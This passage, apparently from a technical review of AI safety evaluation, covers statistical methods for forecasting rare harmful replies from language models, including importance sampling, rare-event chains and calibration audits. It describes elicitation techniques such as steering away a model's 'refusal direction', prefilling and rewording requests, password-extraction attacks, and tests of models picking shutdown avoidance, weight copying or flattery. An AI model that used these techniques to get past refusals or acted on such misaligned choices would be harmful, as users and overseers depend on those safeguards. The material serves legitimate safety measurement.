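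The method requires realistic conversations but no log-probabilities. When Williams and colleagues also tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside evaluator could do the same, but finding no failures in 100,000 replies would only put an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

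### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply, and that chance is much higher for some prompts than for others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures too rare to sample. They measure this chance, the elicitation probability p, for each prompt in an evaluation set, then extrapolate from the highest values to estimate the highest values in a much larger set.

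They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, runs from zero for a certain event to infinity for an impossible one. The outer logarithm stretches this range over the whole number line, and the minus sign gives riskier prompts higher scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

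where a is negative. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and fits a and b by ordinary least squares. In a set of m prompts, the i-th highest score counts as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of prompts exceeds. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the evaluator sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The elicitation probability at that score is exp(−exp(−ψ)).

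The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, so log S is linear there. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with how regularly a model's loss falls during training. They don't prove that elicitation probabilities must follow this pattern, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

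Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points, in place of the usual ten, gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5:

| Share of prompts | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ |
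| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two thirds. The forecast probability therefore grows by a smaller factor each time and never exceeds 1. Extrapolating log p in a straight line would give probabilities of 0.01, then 1, then 100, which is impossible.

Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from the line. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, which comes to 0.017 for 100,000 prompts in the example. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.1, the example's line gives about one prompt in 2.6 million.

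The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. With a million prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, that chance is 63%. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using measured values for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for the extremes.

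### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts about each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

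Across all the set sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. If 72% of forecasts had a logarithmic error of at most 1 and the average was 1.7, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. A developer relying on a single forecast could not tell which group it was in.

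The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its average logarithmic error was also lower than the baseline's for both behaviour frequency (0.8 against 3.7) and aggregate risk (1.3 against 2.5).

The tests of misaligned actions used two-option multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these tests, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They wrote the start of the model's answer and read the probability of the misaligned option's letter. The average error in forecasting the worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

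Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes this as 2.5 times less error. The advantage was smaller where a forecast would be most useful, on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The errors on those questions were 0.14 and 0.18.

A text-only evaluator could run this multiple-choice test. With 100 one-letter replies per system prompt, the standard error of a probability near one half is 0.05, so 1,000 system prompts would take 100,000 replies. The misuse tests are harder to run from text alone because the probabilities they estimate are much smaller.

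### Fixed sentences, keywords and sampled replies

Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence. For each substance, Jones and colleagues wrote a short sentence containing harmful information and computed its log-probability as a reply to each prompt. This takes only one pass through the model per prompt, but it requires an interface that scores supplied text, which the leading commercial providers do not offer.

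Like the probability of any single wording, this proxy is only a lower bound on the elicitation probability. If a harmful reply has a thousand possible wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, the total probability is one in a thousand, and the fixed sentence's probability understates the total by a factor of a thousand. The gap can also vary between prompts, so the proxy can rank them incorrectly. For example, a prompt that asks for a numbered list makes the fixed sentence very unlikely, but the harmful content may be just as likely as before.

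Jones and colleagues' other proxy is the probability of one important keyword in the sentence, given the prompt and the sentence's earlier words. These probabilities are larger, and an evaluator with prefill and top-k log-probabilities could read them as long as the keyword is among the top k. But the proxy measures the model's behavior after it has begun to comply. As they note, it matches a real attack only if the attacker can prefill the reply.

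They also ran a smaller experiment that needs only text. They sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. For substances where fewer than ten prompts produced a hit, they sampled 500 replies per prompt, so the total was between one and five million replies per substance. The count includes paraphrases, so it is much closer to the real quantity, though it would also include a refusal that mentioned the keyword.

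The forecasts from sampled replies had an average logarithmic error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47. When a prompt in the larger set exceeded an elicitation probability of 0.5 and none in the evaluation set had, the forecast predicted it 75% of the time. These errors are not comparable with the 1.7 for fixed sentences, because the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were high enough to show up in a few hundred replies, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

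Sampling cannot measure the much lower probabilities in the worked example. The riskiest of those 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁴, so 500 replies to it would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. Every estimate would most likely be zero, and an estimate of zero has no finite score to fit.

At somewhat higher rates, sampling noise can look like a tail of riskier prompts. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same elicitation probability of 0.005, and the evaluator samples 100 replies to each. By luck alone, about 14 prompts will produce three or more harmful replies, and there is an 81% chance that at least one will produce four or more. The ten highest estimates would then all be at least 0.03, six times the true value, and the line fitted to them would predict even riskier prompts in deployment. An evaluator can check for this by sampling fresh replies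 to the top prompts, because estimates inflated by luck will tend to fall back towards the average.

### When the straight line fails

The ten highest scores in a set of 1,000 prompts occupy positions from 10 in 1,001 to 1 in 1,001. The fit therefore covers one factor of ten, and a forecast for 100,000 prompts extrapolates over two more. Small differences in which prompts are sampled can change the slope of the fitted line. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random evaluation sets, the logarithmic error fell from 0.80 to 0.38. An evaluator who can only run one set can't do this averaging.

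*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the ten-point fit is also biased. The highest of 1,000 random scores tends to lie further out in the tail than the one-in-1,001 position the fit assigns to it. This makes the forecast too high on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. For a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation, the average forecast equals the expected maximum of a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. For a thousandfold extrapolation, the paper's formula gives a factor of almost ten. The bias makes the forecast more cautious, and an evaluator can remove it by adjusting the positions assigned to the scores.

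A kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set is more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual and effective attack. A set of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 would have about nine. If the set misses the attack, the line would describe only the ordinary prompts, and the fit would not reveal the problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using real prompts that WildChat's moderation data marks as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at at least one deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

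Those factors probably overstate the usual error, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest set Jones and colleagues used and the figures are for the worst sizes. The change of direction is still worrying. Jones and colleagues mostly overestimated the risk, but they tested on prompts that one model wrote from one set of instructions, and such prompts are likely to be more alike than those of real users.

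Fitting a better curve may not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can succeed from common prompts alone if a model's scores on them carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They propose fine-tuning the model until its riskiest prompts follow the line, which requires control of the weights.

The method also assumes that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The distributions can differ because attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, and users find new uses for new models. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts meant to extract a secret password from a model. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others.

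Jones and colleagues could check their worst-query forecasts only against sets up to 900 times larger than the evaluation set, because they also had to measure the true values. Going from 1,000 prompts to a day of ChatGPT traffic means extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than twice the distance they tested, although they expect it to need "only slightly more extrapolation". New kinds of prompt also become more likely as the number of prompts grows.

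### What text-only access can still forecast

Other text-only methods can go beyond plain sampling by estimating a different quantity. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 replies per problem to predict how often a model will succeed at least once in as many as 1,000 attempts. The method extrapolates to more attempts at the same problems, so it does not address untested prompts.

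In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate tail probabilities over prompts generated with a second, open model. They convert random numbers into a string of that model's tokens and send the text to the model under test. They keep the prompts with the most extreme replies, make small changes to the underlying random numbers, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three thresholds and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.0003.

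With as few as 200 queries, the method estimated how often a prompt triggers an excessively long reply from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works well for length because each reply shows how close it came to the target, whereas a refusal reveals much less about how close the model came to complying. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment, because the prompts are artificial. The method also requires the model to pick its most likely token every time, a setting that some of the newest interfaces no longer offer. It is therefore at best a weaker test for harmful replies to real users.

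Importance sampling, which samples from an altered distribution and corrects for the change, can estimate the elicitation probabilities used in a forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied it to 30% of 7,725 prompts and found that the results closely predicted the risk in the other 70%. This test extrapolated by a factor of only 2.3, and many of the prompts were paraphrases of one another.

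Plain sampling is enough to measure the overall rate of a behaviour in a fixed stream of prompts down to about one in 10,000, where an estimate with 10% relative error takes a million replies. Between one in 10,000 and one in a million, sampling is *possible at higher cost*, mostly for developers. Below one in a million, a precise estimate takes more than 100 million graded replies and is *ruled out* for practically any outside evaluator. A developer might still establish an upper bound somewhat below one in a million.

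Forecasting the worst prompt reaches its limit sooner, because the evaluator has to measure each prompt separately. About ten harmful replies per prompt are enough, since the double logarithm shrinks the error. At an elicitation probability of 0.001, ten harmful replies give a relative error of 32%, which moves the score by only about 0.05. For an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts, the cost depends on the tenth-riskiest one, the lowest point in the fit:

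| Elicitation probability of the tenth-riskiest prompt | Replies needed | Verdict for text-only access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | possible at higher cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | possible at higher cost, mainly for developers |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | ruled out for outside evaluators |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 billion | ruled out |

Jones and colleagues suggest saving compute by no longer sampling prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. This could save a lot of compute in the first row, where a few hundred replies are enough to tell the prompts apart, but in the last row that would take hundreds of thousands of replies per prompt.

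With an interface that scores supplied text, the last row takes 1,000 requests instead of ten billion, but only for one fixed sentence. This method works best for models that answer without reasoning first. With a reasoning model, the evaluator would have to average the sentence's probability over many reasoning traces for each prompt, and a rare trace that leads to compliance could be as hard to find as the harmful reply itself.

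## Sampling from the tail of a model's outputs

Forecasts of rare failures need an elicitation probability for each prompt, which is the probability that the model gives a bad reply to it. Plain sampling takes about 100/p replies to measure a probability p to within 10%. Importance sampling can sharply reduce that number. The evaluator alters the model to make the bad reply common, samples from the altered model, and uses log-probabilities to correct for the alteration.

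### Reweighting replies from an altered model

Let P(x) be the probability that the target model, the one under test, gives reply x to a fixed prompt. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is bad and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x) over all bad replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), the reply's probability under the altered model, leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σₓ P(x) · h(x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

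The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the altered model, which statisticians call the proposal. The evaluator therefore draws k replies from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ · h(xᵢ), with weight wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Suppose one bad reply has a log-probability of −150.0 under the target model and −141.7 under the altered model. Its weight is exp(−150.0 + 141.7) = exp(−8.3), or about 0.00025. Harmless replies contribute zero. If the altered model produces bad replies 40% of the time, and their average weight is 0.00025, the target model's true rate is 0.4 × 0.00025 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

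Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, explain that this estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every bad reply the target model can produce. Its variance is

(E_Q[w² · h] − p²) / k

where E_Q is the average over the proposal's replies. If every bad reply in the example had a weight of exactly 0.00025, an estimate with a 10% standard error would take 150 draws, compared with a million for plain sampling. The ideal proposal would write only bad replies, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the answer. Building that proposal requires knowing the answer already, so practical methods settle for an approximation.

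### When a few weights dominate

The reduction in draws depends on the weights being similar. This is harder to achieve for long replies because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of that ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 1.4, and if it is roughly normally distributed, the example takes about 1,750 draws. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, it takes about 745,000 draws, which is hardly better than plain sampling.

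An estimate can also look precise while being badly wrong. Suppose one bad reply in 500 has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 0.00005. The average weight is still 0.00025, so the true rate is still one in ten thousand. But in 1,000 draws there is a 45% chance that no heavy reply appears. The evaluator would then report a rate of about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, with a relative standard error of 4%. If one heavy reply appears, the estimate rises to 0.00012, and that reply accounts for 83% of it.

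A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the bad replies' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. Four hundred equal weights give 400, while the run with one heavy reply gives 1.4. But the run that misses the heavy replies also gives 400, so a high value is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. Evaluators can draw more samples and watch for upward jumps in the estimate, repeat it with a differently built proposal, or compare it with plain sampling on prompts where the rate is high enough to measure that way.

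Another check is whether the average weight of all replies, including harmless ones, is close to 1, as it should be. A different average can indicate mistakes such as a wrong temperature or prompt format. This check can't detect the missing heavy replies in this example, because their total probability is less than one in ten thousand.

### A steered model as the proposal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested importance sampling on five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. They first used ordinary sampling to see how much harmful behavior is missed when only one reply per request is checked. A judge model graded each reply from 0 to 1, and replies graded 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

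| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one most-likely reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests. But judge errors probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B, since the same judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

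Angell and colleagues created the proposal using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. They recorded that activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction at every layer and token made the model more likely to comply.

Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but moves the proposal further from the target model, which spreads out the weights. Two adjustments bring it closer. *Mixing* draws each token from a blend of the two models. If the target model's share of the blend is α, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. *Switching* uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the target model for the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under the proposal and the target model, so they cancel out of the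 weight. In the example where the log ratio varies by 0.2 per token, switching after 20 tokens reduces the number of draws from 745,000 to about 460, provided the share of bad replies and their average weight stay the same.

Angell and colleagues tried a grid of steering strengths, mixing shares and switching points on a tenth of the requests, then used the best combination for all of them. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report measuring rates near 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

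The evidence for accuracy is weaker at 10⁻⁴ than at higher rates. At that rate, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful reply on average, which makes them a poor reference. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples, and if it produces one, its reference value is ten times too high. The agreement is more convincing at a rate of 10⁻³, where the reference has about ten harmful replies and a 95% interval from roughly half to twice the estimate.

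The method also worked on innocent questions, where the misbehaviour was flattering agreement with the user or invented facts. On 20 questions for each behaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

Simply rewording a request can also shift the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful paraphrase.

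Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so the results were checked with plain sampling. On 100 requests with 100 replies each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A precise rate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

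### The permissions each step uses

The experiment used the weights throughout, but its steps differ in what they need from the target model:

| Step | Permission |
|---|---|
| Build the steered version and sample from it | Weights |
| Mix the two models at each token | Full logits at each position, and control over the next token |
| Switch back to the target model | Prefill |
| Calculate P(x) for each sampled reply | Scoring supplied text |
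| Judge the replies | Text only |

Angell and colleagues list prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering for making an unsafe proposal. An evaluator could sample from a closed model under a system prompt that encourages harmful replies, and the log-probabilities of the generated tokens would give Q(x). But the weight also requires P(x), the probability of the same text under the original prompt. To get P(x), the evaluator would have to score supplied text, which the leading commercial interfaces don't allow.

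Prefill and top-k log-probabilities might be enough if the proposal writes only a short opening. The evaluator could write a 20-token opening with an open model, look up each token's probability under the target model, and let the target model finish the reply. For 500 openings, this takes 10,000 lookups and 500 continuations. But if the target model nearly always refuses, the first words of a compliant reply may fall outside the top 20 tokens, and assigning those openings zero probability would make the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues leave a version that uses only prefill and output logits to future work.

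With prefill but no log-probabilities, an evaluator would have to estimate each token's probability by counting how often the model samples it. At 100 draws per token, the 500 openings would require a million short generations. That would take no less compute than using plain sampling to find an output that occurs once in ten thousand samples, and 100 draws would be too few to estimate the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

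Fluctuations in the returned log-probabilities also matter more here than in a multiple-choice test. If each token's value has an independent error of 0.05, the total over 200 tokens has an error of about 0.7, enough to change the weight by a factor of two. Switching early limits this error too, because fewer tokens enter the weight.

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that answer without reasoning. They extend the method to reasoning models by computing the importance weight over the reasoning trace as well as the answer. An outside evaluator would need an interface that returns log-probabilities for a trace written by the proposal model, and the weights could vary far more over a trace of thousands of tokens.

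### Finding an example and estimating its rate

An auditor who wants to know whether a model can behave badly at all may need only one convincing example. Developers can use such examples to diagnose the cause of the behaviour or to train a monitor. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) uses log-probabilities to search for them. It extends BLOOM, an automated auditing program. In BLOOM, one model invents scenarios from a description of a behaviour, converses with the target model, and scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for the behaviour's presence.

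Their extension changes both sides of the conversation. The auditor revises its messages after seeing which earlier attempts scored well, and a procedure called LogitTilt changes how the target model picks its tokens. At each position, it calculates two sets of log-probabilities from the same model and combines them:

score(token) = log P(token | conversation) + β · log P(token | conversation, eliciting prompt)

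The eliciting prompt asks for the behaviour and includes a short prefill. β sets the strength of the tilt, and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the model normally gives "Sorry" a probability of 99% and "Sure" 1%. Under the eliciting prompt, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. The tilted probability of "Sure" is then 8% with β = 1 and 45% with β = 2. LogitTilt also excludes tokens whose normal probability is below a set floor, to keep the replies plausible.

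Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours on four open models with roughly four billion parameters each. For the same computing time, BLOOM-WILT scored higher than keeping the best of several ordinary BLOOM conversations in 30 of 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. The method can fail if the model refuses even under the eliciting prompt, because the second set of log-probabilities then gives little guidance. Skapars and Manino suggest this may be why no method raised Gemma-4-E4B's score above 50% on the same behaviour.

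The 100% is an average severity score over conversations that the search had pushed towards the behaviour. Neither it nor the other percentages measure how often the model misbehaves. The text's plausibility, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the unaltered model, was 40% for BLOOM-WILT and 27.5% for the ordinary conversations, but this doesn't give a rate either. At 40% per token, a particular 200-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, which is only a lower bound on the behaviour's rate.

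Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to match the score of a single tilted reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The average score of ordinary replies did not reliably predict this number. For political bias, the average was 28% in Qwen3.5-4B and 27% in Gemma-4-E4B, but matching the tilted reply took 63 samples in one model and 491 in the other.

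By the same counts, a text-only auditor would need 898 replies for each of 100 scenarios in the hardest case, and would have to grade all of the roughly 90,000 replies. Finding examples is therefore *possible at higher cost* for behaviours about as rare as these. BLOOM-WILT itself doesn't work with a text-only interface. With prefill and top-k log-probabilities, an evaluator could build a tilted reply one token at a time, using two requests per token. The probability floor would help, because it excludes many of the tokens that a top-k list leaves out.

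In principle, an auditor could also use tilted replies for importance sampling by recording the probability of drawing each one. The auditor would have to remove the floor, because it makes some bad replies impossible to draw and so biases the estimate downwards. The auditor would also have to keep every reply, because a sample of only the highest-scoring ones no longer follows the distribution it was drawn from.

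### Rare replies without model probabilities

Some methods concentrate on rare replies without calculating any weight from the model's probabilities. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a Markov chain method from physics, in which each sample is a modification of the one before. The evaluator takes a reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the length is fixed, the new version replaces the old one with probability

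min(1, exp(b · (new score − old score)))

where the score measures the property of interest and b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. At b = 1, a change that lowers the score by 1 still goes through 37% of the time, which helps the chain avoid getting stuck.

The general acceptance rule for such chains includes the probabilities of the old and new endings. These probabilities cancel here because the same model generates the endings and defines the distribution under study. To recover the original rates, the evaluator runs chains at several values of b and combines the results with a formula that uses only the scores.

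Researchers could therefore use the method through standard interfaces, as Dorman and colleagues point out, but only through those with prefill, since the model has to continue from the cut. With a reasoning model, the evaluator would also have to cut and continue the reasoning trace, or the chain would never explore other traces.

They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often it writes text that is hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with as many tokens. To check convergence, they discarded any value of b at which separate chains disagreed too much. Some estimates far in the tail still changed substantially when they doubled the length of the chains, but they think the order of magnitude is probably right.

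Reading difficulty changes gradually as the text changes, but harmfulness often doesn't. If nearly every reply is a refusal with a score of zero, the chain accepts every change and is no better than plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a substitute score that varies smoothly and tracks the real one. An evaluator would have to show that partial progress towards a harmful reply is visible in the text.

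Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead divide the sampling effort among unfinished replies. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001. After 20 tokens, 990 have begun to refuse and 10 have begun to comply. The evaluator keeps 500 continuations in each group, copying the compliant openings and dropping some of the refusals. The compliant group's total weight is still 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If five of the 500 end in a harmful reply, the estimated rate is 0.0001. This estimate is rough because the counts are small, but 1,000 replies sampled normally would probably have included no harmful ones.

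Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the replies, although poor groups make it less precise. They group replies by the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. An evaluator could instead group them by a judge's score of the unfinished text, and would then need only prefill access. They also note that the same samples remain usable if the definition of harm changes, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce the replies that the new one covers. The method helps little if compliant openings are so rare that none appears among the first 1,000.

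Log-probabilities add only a little to a sample that already concentrates on the tail. Re and colleagues used the recorded next-token probabilities to refine Dorman and colleagues' estimates, which reduced the variance by a median of 12%. That was equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations, which is useful in a study that uses millions of them but doesn't change what is feasible.

With text-only access, plain sampling is the only way to estimate the rate of harmful replies to one prompt, so the earlier conclusions about its range still apply. Prefill might extend that range. Dorman and colleagues measured readability, and Liu and colleagues used internal activity, so neither method has been shown to extend the range for harmful replies using text alone.

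### Rare prompts from outputs alone

Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long replies with RARETRAP, which varies the prompt instead of the reply. Each prompt has 40 tokens, derived from 200 random numbers and the vocabulary of a second, surrogate model. The first stage uses 1,000 prompts. Each later stage raises the threshold, keeps the 100 prompts with the most extreme replies, and adds 900 altered ones that also pass it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses rising thresholds but moves its samples with gradients, which commercial interfaces don't return.

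Four stages take 3,700 queries and can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The relative error would be about 19% if the samples within each stage were independent, but the similarity between neighbouring prompts makes it larger. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 prompts for a 19% error.

Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours, runaway length and repetition. Using 1,900 queries, they estimated that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had a 1.3% probability of producing a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. In nearly all of these replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have seen no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.03%, from 3,700 queries. Runs of as few as 200 queries were enough only for open models that showed the behaviour on at least a tenth of the first prompts.

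Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations, two for each behaviour, with five runs in each. In each configuration, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered and describe much smaller estimates as unvalidated. Checking a probability of 0.03% by direct sampling, to within 10%, would take about 300,000 prompts.

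Agreement with direct sampling shows that the arithmetic is right for a given set of artificial prompts, but the choice of prompts matters at least as much. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the probability of runaway length was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is further evidence that these prompts are unlike ordinary requests.

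Evaluators comparing models therefore need to keep the surrogate and the prompt settings the same. They should also check whether the threshold stalls between stages. In one run with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and Eshra and colleagues reported no probability for that run. Within these limits, the test for runaway length works equally well without log-probabilities, since everything it measures is in the output.

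## Auditing calibration

Even a model that rarely fails is easier to use safely if people can tell which of its answers to doubt. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives examples of failure that include invented court decisions and wrong drug doses, presented with complete certainty to people who can't check them. The paper also reviews the published reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports includes calibration, so outsiders who want the figure have to measure it themselves.

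### Two measures and a ten-answer example

An evaluator needs a confidence and a grade for each answer. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

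ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

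A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, because six of them are right. But its confidence would be useless for picking out the mistakes, and its Brier score would rise to 0.24. A third measure, AUROC, shows the problem more clearly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the original model and 0.5 for the model that always reports 0.6, which is the same as guessing.

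Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for an audit. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of 0.14 on ten answers by chance alone, so the 0.15 above is no evidence of a problem. With 1,000 answers, that average falls to about 0.014.

### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

Suppose a user asks a model whether two drugs are safe together, and it answers "yes". The model gave the token "yes" a probability of 0.70, but when the user asks how sure it is, it writes "95%". When an evaluator sends the same question 20 times, 14 of the replies say "yes". People call all three numbers the model's confidence, but an evaluator gets each one differently.

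| Kind of confidence | Procedure | Access | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the log-probability of the answer's tokens | Log-probabilities of generated tokens, or scoring supplied text | How likely the model was to write that answer at that point |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the answer | Text only | What the model tells its user |
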